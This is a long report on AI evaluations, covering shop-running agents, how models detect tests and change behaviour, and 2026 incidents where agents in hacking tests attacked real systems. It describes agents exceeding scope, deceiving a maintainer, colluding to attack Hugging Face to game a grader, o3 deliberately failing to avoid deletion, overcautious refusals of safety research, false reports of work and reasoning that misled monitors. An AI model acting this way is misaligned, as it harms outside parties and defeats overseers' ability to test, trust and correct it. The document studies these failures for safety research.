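Most of the trial used models from the first half of 2025, although participants received GPT-5 when it came out in August. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst case, since later models and better tools could help novices more. The trial is good evidence that models with high scores on written tests did not give beginners a large benefit that summer, but it cannot establish how much help a novice would get from a model released in late 2026, particularly one that can guide each step with pictures or operate laboratory equipment.

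### Running a shop

Running a shop tests many abilities together, including pricing, planning and dealing with customers. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs simulated a vending machine business in *Vending-Bench* (2025). An agent starts with $500 and runs the machine for many simulated days, ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a daily fee. A formula decides how much the customers buy. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. In its worst run, the model finished with $476, less than it started with.

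In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs then let a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. People stocked the shelves, but the agent chose the products, set the prices and answered customers' messages. The shop lost money. Customers talked the agent into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind.

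The lack of persuasive customers in the simulation probably explains much of the difference. Simulated demand came from a formula that responded to prices, so the agent never faced invented reasons for a discount. This resembles the lack of defenders in a cyber sandbox, although the shop's customers were mostly joking. Most of them also worked for an AI company and enjoyed testing the agent's limits, so an ordinary shop might have done better. The simulation and the real shop also used different models and tools, and a single month in one office can't give a reliable average.

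Project Vend's second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went better. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and had better tools for tracking customers, stock and costs. It also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Losing weeks became rare, even as the business expanded to other cities. Because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the procedures together, the improvement cannot be credited to the newer models alone. Anthropic considered the required checks especially important, while a second agent acting as manager helped much less.

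Customers could still manipulate the agent. It was ready to agree a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until someone pointed out that US law bans such deals. Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in their newsroom and persuaded it to give away nearly all its stock. Andon Labs has since made its simulation harder. *Vending-Bench 2*, released in November 2025, includes suppliers who try to overcharge the agent, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

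## Can models tell they are being tested, and does it change what they do?

A model running a simulated shop may work out that the suppliers and customers aren't real, even if some are dishonest or angry. Researchers measure this evaluation awareness by asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test, counting its unprompted remarks about testing, or looking for a distinction between tests and real use in its internal activity. These methods often give different results. A model may be able to recognise a test but never consider whether it is in one, or it may notice and not mention it. It may also notice without changing its behaviour.

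Williams and colleagues studied OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in standard tests and in real ChatGPT conversations. They gave a separate copy of the model each complete transcript and asked whether it came from a test. They also monitored the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. They used one monitor to look for statements that the model was in an alignment test, which checks whether it behaves as its developers intend. They used another to look for metagaming, which is reasoning about how somebody will grade or oversee the work.

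| Share of transcripts in which | Standard tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| a copy of the model, when asked, said "test" | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| the model reasoned that it was in an alignment test | 1.20% to 26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| the model engaged in metagaming | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

The copy usually relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

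A model with harmful aims could exploit this large difference. If it distinguished real conversations from tests as accurately as this copy did, and misbehaved only when it judged a conversation to be real, it would misbehave in at most 1.1% of test conversations but in 94.6% of real ones. The comparison provides no evidence that GPT-5.2 does this. The copy was answering a direct question, while GPT-5.2 itself said it was in an alignment test in at most 27% of those tests.

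### Asking a model directly

Li and colleagues used EvalDetectBench to compare how well 12 models classify transcripts. Their collection had 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model several questions about every transcript and used the share of "test" answers as its score. They then calculated the AUROC, a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups:

AUROC = P(*s*ₜ > *s*ᵣ) + ½P(*s*ₜ = *s*ᵣ)

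Here *s*ₜ is the score of a randomly chosen test transcript and *s*ᵣ is the score of a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three large developers scored highest in its family, so models from late 2026 may score higher.

A model's answer about whether it is being tested depends heavily on how the question is worded. On two sets of work-like tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but did so at least 89% of the time when asked where the interaction came from. A set of questions that suits one model can also lower another's AUROC by up to 0.08, which is more than the gap between some of the models.

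Judges' scores also depended on which model wrote the transcript, and this explained 11.25% of the variation. Every judge rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than real conversations with other models. An evaluator who compares one model's test transcripts with another model's real conversations may therefore be measuring a difference in writing style.

Li and colleagues treat results from direct questioning as an upper bound on what a model would notice by itself, because a model that cannot identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has established. The question itself may also make the model more likely to call a transcript a test. If this raises every transcript's score equally, the AUROC stays the same because their order does not change. If it raises the scores of ambiguous real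 conversations more than those of obvious tests, the AUROC will be wrong.

### Counting unprompted remarks

Evaluators can search a model's reasoning and answers for remarks about testing. This avoids suggesting to the model that it is being tested, but it misses any recognition the model leaves unstated. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of two Claude models. When the institute asked the models after each interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Unprompted remarks about testing fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6, so a developer who counted only those remarks would have concluded that the newer model noticed tests less often.

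O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* gives recognition rates of 72% and 80% for these models. The rates probably come from a different way of asking, but they rose as the remarks declined.

Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it. *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, by Montoya, Haskins and Adams, studied coding models trained to use type hints (labels for the kind of data a program expects) more often in tests than in ordinary work, so the hints showed when a model was treating a task as a test. The researchers regenerated parts of the models' reasoning until it no longer mentioned testing. The main model still used hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller one 65.3 points more often.

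*Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* reports a more reassuring result from experiments on similar models. Nearly all of these models' awareness of being tested normally appeared in their written output, and much of it went unstated only when they had to answer immediately without reasoning. How much awareness is missed by counting remarks about being tested therefore depends on the model and on whether it reasons before answering.

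Counting remarks about being tested can also overstate how often models believe they are in a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) counted any mention of a possible test, even a hypothetical one, and the models often raised the possibility and then carried on as if the work were real. GPT-5 made no such remarks, but the team could not read its reasoning, so their absence is only weak evidence that it did not recognise the tests.

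### Reading internal activity

A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can search these for a difference between tests and real use, even if the model never mentions one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this for six models whose internals are publicly available. They used a linear probe, which they built in three steps:

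1. They gave the model 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator.
2. They subtracted the activations for the evaluator prompt from those for the user prompt and averaged the 16 differences. This gave a direction, *v*, that runs from "evaluator" towards "real user".
3. For any new prompt with activations *a*, they calculated the score *s* = *a*·*v*/‖*v*‖. A higher score means that the activations look more like those for a real user.

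The researchers then used the probe to separate real chats from questions in MASK, a test of honesty. The AUROC was above 0.7 at each model's best layer. Yet an automatic judge found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the MASK questions. The probe's scores did not reliably predict which prompts led the models to mention testing. The correlation stayed below 0.19, roughly what a random direction would give.

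One explanation is that the models recognise many tests without mentioning them. Another is that honesty questions and real chats differ in subject and style, so a probe can separate them even if the model has not recognised the test. To choose between these explanations, researchers need to know which prompts a model has recognised as tests.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a model that would show when it believed it was being evaluated. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on more than 160,000 fictional documents about a family of AI models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. They then trained it to stop discussing evaluations or the symbol in its reasoning. The model added the symbol to 5.0% of its answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but to 94.3% when they also told it in its instructions that it was in an evaluation.

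The team tried to predict the symbol from this model's activations before the symbol appeared. They used linear probes, the Jacobian Lens (which translates activations into words) and Activation Oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations). None of these tools consistently beat chance.

This is a serious problem for anyone using such tools to certify that a model did not recognise a particular test. The problem may be partly specific to this experiment, because the team built the tools on the original model and the extra training could have changed the activations the tools rely on. The symbol also indicated some clues better than others. It appeared on 99.7% of answers to multiple-choice knowledge questions, so the model seemed to respond mainly to whether a prompt looked like an exam.

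### Clues in the environment and in the task

Souly and colleagues at the AI Security Institute distinguish between clues in a test's environment and clues in its task. If the online shop's dummy payment service returns the same transaction number every time, the repeated number is an environment clue. A simulated manager's request that the agent hide refunds from the auditors is a task clue, because it resembles something an evaluator would invent.

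The repeated number is a sandbox artifact, since the real payment service would not produce it, but the manager's request may not be. If a real manager made the same request, the agent might suspect a test then too, and its sandbox behaviour would still be a fair guide to its behaviour in deployment. If an evaluator changed the test so that the agent no longer suspected it was being tested, the forecast could get worse.

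This argument holds only if the same kinds of request occur in deployment. Many of the worst risks arise in high-stakes work that companies do not yet give to models, so a model has good reason to suspect that such a task is a test. Once companies assign that work, an agent that handles sensitive requests every day may stop suspecting a test, and earlier test results may no longer apply.

To separate the two kinds of clue, the team started with records of its colleagues' work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A model summarised the task in each session, and the team ran the same tasks in a simulated version of the tool. Because the tasks were the same, any remaining difference had to come from the environment. The team then showed models a real and a simulated transcript and asked which came from a test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, an early version of Claude Opus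 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

The models were much better at recognising tests when the simulated agent had an opportunity to sabotage AI safety research. They often cited the high stakes and sensitivity of the work. The environment had become fairly convincing to them, but the tasks still stood out from ordinary coding.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found that awareness depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. It also found that removing metacognitive instructions, which ask a model to reflect on its own thinking, eliminated awareness even in capable models. If the deployed product has no such instructions, an evaluator can remove this source of awareness by deleting a few lines from the test.

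### Does recognition change behaviour?

A simple way to study how recognising a test affects a model is to tell it that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a note to each prompt saying it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The models mentioned testing more often, and their answers became much less biased. This suggests that they had not already been acting as though they were being tested. But the note may also have worked as a hint to be careful, so models that recognise a test for themselves may not change as much.

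Researchers can also alter a model's activations while it works, a technique called steering. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic suppressed activity associated with fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then mentioned testing less often and misbehaved more. A similar Anthropic experiment on Opus 4.6 modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic reported that the later Sonnet 5 mentioned testing significantly more than its predecessors, but that this awareness had only modestly affected its behaviour so far.

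Steering may exaggerate the effect of recognising a test because it can also change other things. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that were unusually active or inactive when a model wrote about being tested. They fixed 5,000 of these neurons at their average level for other text. Across several models and sets of harmful requests, the share of responses that mentioned testing fell from 12.6–51.8% to at most 1.4%.

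Suppressing the neurons also reduced refusals of harmful requests in QwQ-32B, the model the team studied most closely. Refusals fell even in responses that had never mentioned testing, and the remarks about testing explained only 4% to 10% of the decrease. Some of the neurons contributed directly to refusing. When the team preserved that contribution and suppressed the rest, about half of the decrease disappeared, while remarks about testing stayed rare. Attributing the whole decrease to a loss of test awareness would therefore greatly overestimate how much awareness mattered.

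Experiments that edit models' reasoning have given mixed results. Donnelly and colleagues cite one in which adding or removing reasoning about evaluation changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which such edits had at most small effects on the answers of several open models. Researchers also use gaps in how often models comply with requests to detect those that behave differently when observed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1%.

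Models can also behave worse when they recognise a test. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, note that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if complying seems to have no real consequences. Their steering experiments changed safety-related behaviour in different directions in different models. Hsu and Arnesen's finding of worse behaviour in tests fits this pattern. The danger is greatest when a model wrongly believes its surroundings are simulated, as in the 2026 cyber tests in which models attacked real systems.

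A model's behaviour may depend as much on the purpose it attributes to a test as on whether it notices the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* divided Qwen3-32B's remarks about being tested into those that described a test of its ability to follow instructions and those that described a test of its boundaries. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its remarks described a test of ability. It refused more often with either kind of remark than with none, but the paper describes that link as a correlation. A more obviously harmful prompt could cause both the suspicion and the refusal.

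*Why did my model do that* suggests a related distinction between a model that infers what an evaluator is measuring and one that only notices that its surroundings seem artificial. The second model has less information to use in adjusting its behaviour. A single rate of evaluation awareness counts both, so a developer could halve the rate without making the results more trustworthy.

A model may also underperform if it has a reason to. O'Brien describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 model found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed. Because the note gave o3 a motive, the test does not show how often a model would hide its abilities in an ordinary test.

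OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show why it is useful to change a model's belief about whether it is being tested, instead of only measuring that belief. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tested whether a model would exceed its permitted scope when given a very hard or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so at a rate of 48%, compared with 0% for Astra. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the situation was easy to recognise as a test, and that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the runs.

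That reasoning makes the zero result less reassuring, but it does not show that Astra would have misbehaved if it had not suspected a test. To find out, evaluators would need a matched version of the test that did not raise Astra's suspicion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

These experiments show that recognising a test changes how some models behave in some tests. The effect varies in size and direction, so the results do not justify a standard correction, such as adding 10 percentage points to every measured rate of misbehaviour.

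### Making a scenario more realistic

Evaluators can also try to keep models from recognising that they are being tested. Much of this work uses Anthropic's Petri, in which one AI model, the auditor, plays the user and makes up the tools' replies to the model being tested, the target. Petri's realism filter scores each of the auditor's actions and returns it for revision if the score is too low.

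*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured realism by showing the target model a Petri transcript and a real one and asking which was more realistic. The win rate is how often the model chose the Petri transcript, so 50% would mean no overall preference. In coding scenarios, the filter left GPT-5.5's win rate at 1% or below, so the filter is clearly not enough for such a model.

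Another approach is to give the target the scaffold it has in deployment. Souly and colleagues studied the requests that Claude Code sends and copied its instructions, tools and way of managing long conversations. In 74% of comparisons, Sonnet 4.5 judged the resulting transcripts less test-like than Petri's. Ahlqvist and colleagues went further and ran each target inside its developer's real coding tool, while the auditor controlled what the tool showed it. This raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for three other models were too small to rule out chance.

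Ahlqvist and colleagues also spent extra computation on every simulated reply:

1. The auditor drafts its next message or tool reply.
2. A copy of the target criticises the draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor rewrites the draft.
4. Another copy of the target compares the two versions and keeps the more realistic one.

In the main experiment, the auditor started with four drafts, put each through two rounds of criticism, and used the one that won a knockout contest. The win rates over about 150 scenarios were:

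| Target | Original Petri | With extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The gains are large relative to the starting points, but every target still usually chose the real transcript. Running longer audits was less effective. For a similar amount of computation, the auditor could take 235 turns instead of 30 and explore several versions of a conversation. On a smaller set of scenarios, the most realistic of these versions won 18% of comparisons for Sonnet 4.6, against 28% for the method with criticism. The longer audits did find more misbehaviour, so they may suit an evaluator who is looking for failures and has little reason to think the model is hiding them.

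Combining the real coding tool with the extra computation worked best in the coding scenarios, raising GPT-5.5's win rate to 9%. But the two methods did not reinforce each other when the team recreated 50 real Claude Code tasks. Neither method alone reached a 20% win rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, even though the simulated and real transcripts began with the same request. Souly and colleagues had come much closer to parity on ordinary tasks. The later study's newer models may be better at spotting a simulation, but its transcripts and software were also different.

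When a model makes fewer remarks about being tested, a scenario can seem more convincing than it is. In a variant of the experiment with Opus 4.7, the average score for stated awareness fell from 19% to under 1% of the maximum. The win rate rose only from 3% to 11%, so the model still picked the real transcript 89% of the time when asked.

Evaluators can avoid simulating much of a test by starting from real sessions. LURE replays a record of an agent's real work and adds a test prompt at the end. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, the resulting tests approach the realism of genuine conversations with users. The added prompt can still reveal the test if it doesn't fit the earlier work. Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations without adding a test prompt. With GPT-5.2, all three measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use.

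### Realistic scenarios that still mislead

A model may behave unrepresentatively even in a scenario it accepts as real. When extra computation was used to make scenarios more realistic, misbehaviour scores rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. After reading the transcripts, Ahlqvist and colleagues attributed the increases to different temptations in the realistic scenarios, rather than to the three models behaving better in the less realistic ones because they suspected a test.

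The original scenarios often presented GPT-5.5 with documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody to consult. It sometimes responded drastically, for example by emailing a regulator. The realistic versions usually included someone it could reach, and it raised its concerns with that person instead. The realistic versions also replaced blunt harmful requests with subtler ones that built up gradually during routine work. Sonnet 4.6 refused the blunt requests but went along with many of the subtle ones, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it had not performed in the realistic versions, partly because the longer tasks gave it more opportunities.

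These changes may have made the scenarios more like deployment, but they prevent a clean measurement of the effect of recognising a test. Gram, a tool for testing Google's Gemini agents, has the same problem. Its developers found that measured sabotage fell to nearly zero when they made the environments more realistic and also removed nudges to misbehave, so either change could explain the fall.

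Revising a test for realism can also make it serve its purpose less well. A judge's score for how closely the GPT-5.5 audits followed their original instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team traced this to the criticism stage, where only about 9% of GPT-5.5's critiques considered the purpose of the test, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. When Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques instead, the audits followed their instructions more closely again. An evaluator who checked only for realism could end up with a convincing conversation that no longer tests the intended behaviour.

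The win rate measures how realistic a model judges a scenario to be, not whether the scenario is accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged Petri's transcripts more realistic than real ones 66% of the time before the improvements and 83% of the time afterwards. Petri's transcripts cannot have been more realistic than real use, so they must have matched Haiku's expectations better. The method also lets copies of the target model shape its test. The team saw no sign that the copies exploited this, but did not investigate it.

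Artificial scenarios can still reveal tendencies that also appear in real work. In the AI Security Institute's simulated research tasks, Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. While preparing the study, institute staff asked Sonnet 4.5 to format descriptions of the test scenarios, and it refused on the grounds that the research involved deception. It also refused at first to help edit transcripts so that models would say they were in deployment, and agreed only after a researcher explained in writing why the work was important. These incidents show that Sonnet 4.5 also refused such work outside the sandbox, but two cases are too few to establish how often.

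## What did the cyber tests that reached real systems reveal in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real people or organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The tests were designed to measure capability rather than conduct. But because the agents' actions had real effects, the incidents provided a rare check on what earlier propensity evaluations had led developers to expect.

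Those evaluations had found only milder problems. Anthropic had earlier reported that Claude Fable 5 talked itself into price-fixing in a simulated business, although the model had previously called the practice unethical. Claude Mythos 5 had scored about the same as its predecessor, Mythos Preview, in alignment tests before release. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 tried to sabotage safety research without prompting, though it warned that the models might have recognised the test and that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, evaluators had also seen no clear need to tell agents not to deceive people, because developers had already trained the models to behave well.

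### Four intrusions during Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI disclosed an attack by its agents on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. It reported them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts revealed nothing else as serious.

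All four incidents happened in exercises from the same outside company. The agent had to find a flag hidden on another machine. According to the prompt, the agent was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left internet access on. The prompt set no limits on where the agent could look.

| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into another organisation's machine and read one person's personal information | Part of the exercise |
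| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, copied user records and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | Simulated, until it recognised the company and stopped |

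The early version of Opus 4.6 had first tried to abandon its task because it had accidentally made its target unreachable. The command for giving up did not work, and the model tried it again seven times during the run.

### The July diagnosis and its correction

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It argued that the models had attacked real systems because they believed, perhaps reasonably, that the systems were simulated. Only the newest of the three models then under review, the internal research model, had stopped when it recognised a real target. Anthropic thought this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but cautioned that three separate incidents were not a controlled comparison.

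In September, Anthropic changed its diagnosis, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also acknowledged that its July description of the models' beliefs had relied too heavily on their own statements. Much of the new evidence came from reruns, in which researchers cut off the record of an incident at a chosen point, changed what the model had just seen, and let the model continue from there many times.

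They also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results its tools had returned during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of these results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. Part of this gap arose because the copies had not seen the prompt's false statement about the internet. The comparison shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but it does not show how much weight the model should have given to the prompt.

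The reruns are stronger evidence that confidence in the simulation was not the main reason for the attack. In some of them, researchers changed a tool's output just before the point where Mythos 5 had committed itself to publishing the package, to make the internet look more real. The change raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns with or without it. If confidence in the simulation had been the main reason, weakening it should have made the attack less common.

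Mythos 5 changed its behaviour when the output included an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. It never went on to publish the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. It seems to have avoided targets it could not interpret as fake, while accepting a considerable risk of harming real ones.

The model also gave inconsistent answers about its situation. Anthropic paused the recorded run at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had chosen its plan, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the package, almost none did, even though it had seen more evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note that operators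 would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools for reading the model's internal activity gave some signs of unstated doubt, but Anthropic considers those results inconclusive on their own.

A model's stated belief can mislead an automated monitor as well as a human investigator. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI model that reviews transcripts after a run, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Developers can't solve this by always discarding the reasoning, because the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's intrusion if that model had not written about the harm it was causing.

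Opus 4.7, by contrast, responded mainly to evidence about permission. It had already written that the company was real, so adding a record of the company's registration made little difference. It acted against the company in 69% of reruns without the record and 67% with it. A banner saying access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and a note from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero. When researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it had permission, it said yes 75% of the time, but it always withdrew the claim when they asked who had given that permission. An evaluator who varied only the realism of the target would have missed the effect of denying permission.

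The research model's good behaviour gives little reason for optimism. When Anthropic reran it from the point where it had recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If its decisions were closely correlated, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

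That model was much more willing to stop when researchers changed its instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every rerun, it used this option within four turns of discovering that its original target was gone.

These percentages describe models already far into a run, and earlier actions can influence later ones. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the latest message was a reminder to stay within the named systems, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. The reruns also used simulated replies and AI graders, so differences between conditions are more reliable than any single rate.

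### Recreating the behaviour in simulation

To see how models would behave from the start of a run, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model took an action such as deceiving a person, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5's rate of severe harm was 82%. The rates for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were 31% and 33%.

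Anthropic warns against treating these figures as rates for real use. The AI auditor running the exercise was trying to provoke misbehaviour, and nobody knows how often the same conditions arise in deployment. In every run where a model caused severe harm, its reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way, which was correct this time because the replication was also a simulation. In about a quarter of the harmful Mythos 5 runs, the model wrote that the infrastructure was real but the people or organisations it met were bots or actors.

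The newer models behaved better partly because they less often concluded that they were in a simulation. Even when they did, they caused severe harm less often than Mythos 5. But the score counts both cases where a model correctly guessed that the exercise was fake and cases where it rejected strong evidence that the exercise was real, and the first kind is less worrying. The replication is therefore better evidence of a difference between models than of how often any of them would attack a real target.

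Anthropic also tested models on three kinds of software work unrelated to hacking, using tasks they could complete only by probing or crossing the edge of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, 70%, though it had caused severe harm in only 27% of the hacking runs. A model's rank in one scenario was therefore an imperfect predictor of its rank in the other.

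### Why the audits missed it

Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that gave a model both mixed signs about whether it was in a simulation and a task with no permitted solution. Either condition alone might have caused little trouble, because a model has less reason to look elsewhere when its task is solvable and can do no outside harm when it is clearly in a closed simulation. Evaluators have to decide which combinations look dangerous because they can't test them all, just as the Shuttle's engineers couldn't simulate every combination of aerodynamic errors.

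The length of the runs may also have mattered. Each incident involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for a model to settle into a course of action. Anthropic has since added the misconfigured exercise to its pre-release tests and is adapting them to include runs of thousands of turns, impossible tasks and groups of agents.

Alignment tests before release had given one faint warning. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks designed to teach it to accept failure and respect boundaries, and one without. The version without these tasks did slightly worse in the tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs, and Anthropic released that version because employees found it more useful. Anthropic now calls removing the tasks a mistake and thinks this probably contributed to the model's behaviour. In later experiments, a version with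 more of this training showed much less biased reasoning.

### The UK test with deliberate internet access

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access to measure what they could do under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. Its incident therefore cannot be blamed on a false statement that the internet was unavailable.

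AISI tested seven models on two practice networks in 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

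Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would overstep in a fresh test. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts, which later agents found and used. The runs were therefore not independent, and that agent's behaviour may have made later agents more likely to overstep.

A mistake in some prompts explains part of this behaviour, because it led agents to believe that they could not succeed within the intended limits. But in other runs, agents had the instructions they needed for the intended solution and still went beyond the limits.

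It is also unclear what the agents believed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes an agent's reasoning that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real", but the agent still seems to have treated the developers there as part of the test. Anthropic saw the same pattern in some of its simulated runs. Asking a model only whether it thinks it is on the real internet would not reveal this pattern, because the model can answer yes and still regard the people it deceives as fictional.

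### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest of these incidents involved ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must attack a program through one specified weakness. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these exercises, intending to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both research organisations.

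These agents understood what their task allowed. The instructions told them to use only the specified weakness, and many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. The investigators found no case in which agents decided that the attack was an intended part of the exercise. One agent acknowledged that it was exceeding the scope but continued, giving its reason as "task impossible, peers doing it". A few agents held back for ethical reasons, and at least one refused to take part. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting humans, and none that alerted them.

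The impossible tasks were a flaw in the benchmark. Its creators estimate that agents cannot complete 30% to 40% of the tasks through the specified weakness. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so they could have passed by submitting the answers.

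In this case, the agents behaved worse because they recognised that they were being tested. They tried to outwit the grading system they imagined, rather than treating the exercise as harmless fiction, and harmed an outside organisation as a result. That motive may be weaker when an agent works for a customer, although the customer's automatic checks could give it a similar reason to cheat.

Tests of single agents could not have revealed everything that happened. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and the group reached technical milestones that the investigators think even a long-running agent could not have reached alone. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been active on the board for at least four hours joined the attack. This figure covers only agents that had found the board. If OpenAI launched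 20,000 agents in all, the 700 attackers would be 3.5% of them, but most of the others may never have had the opportunity to join.

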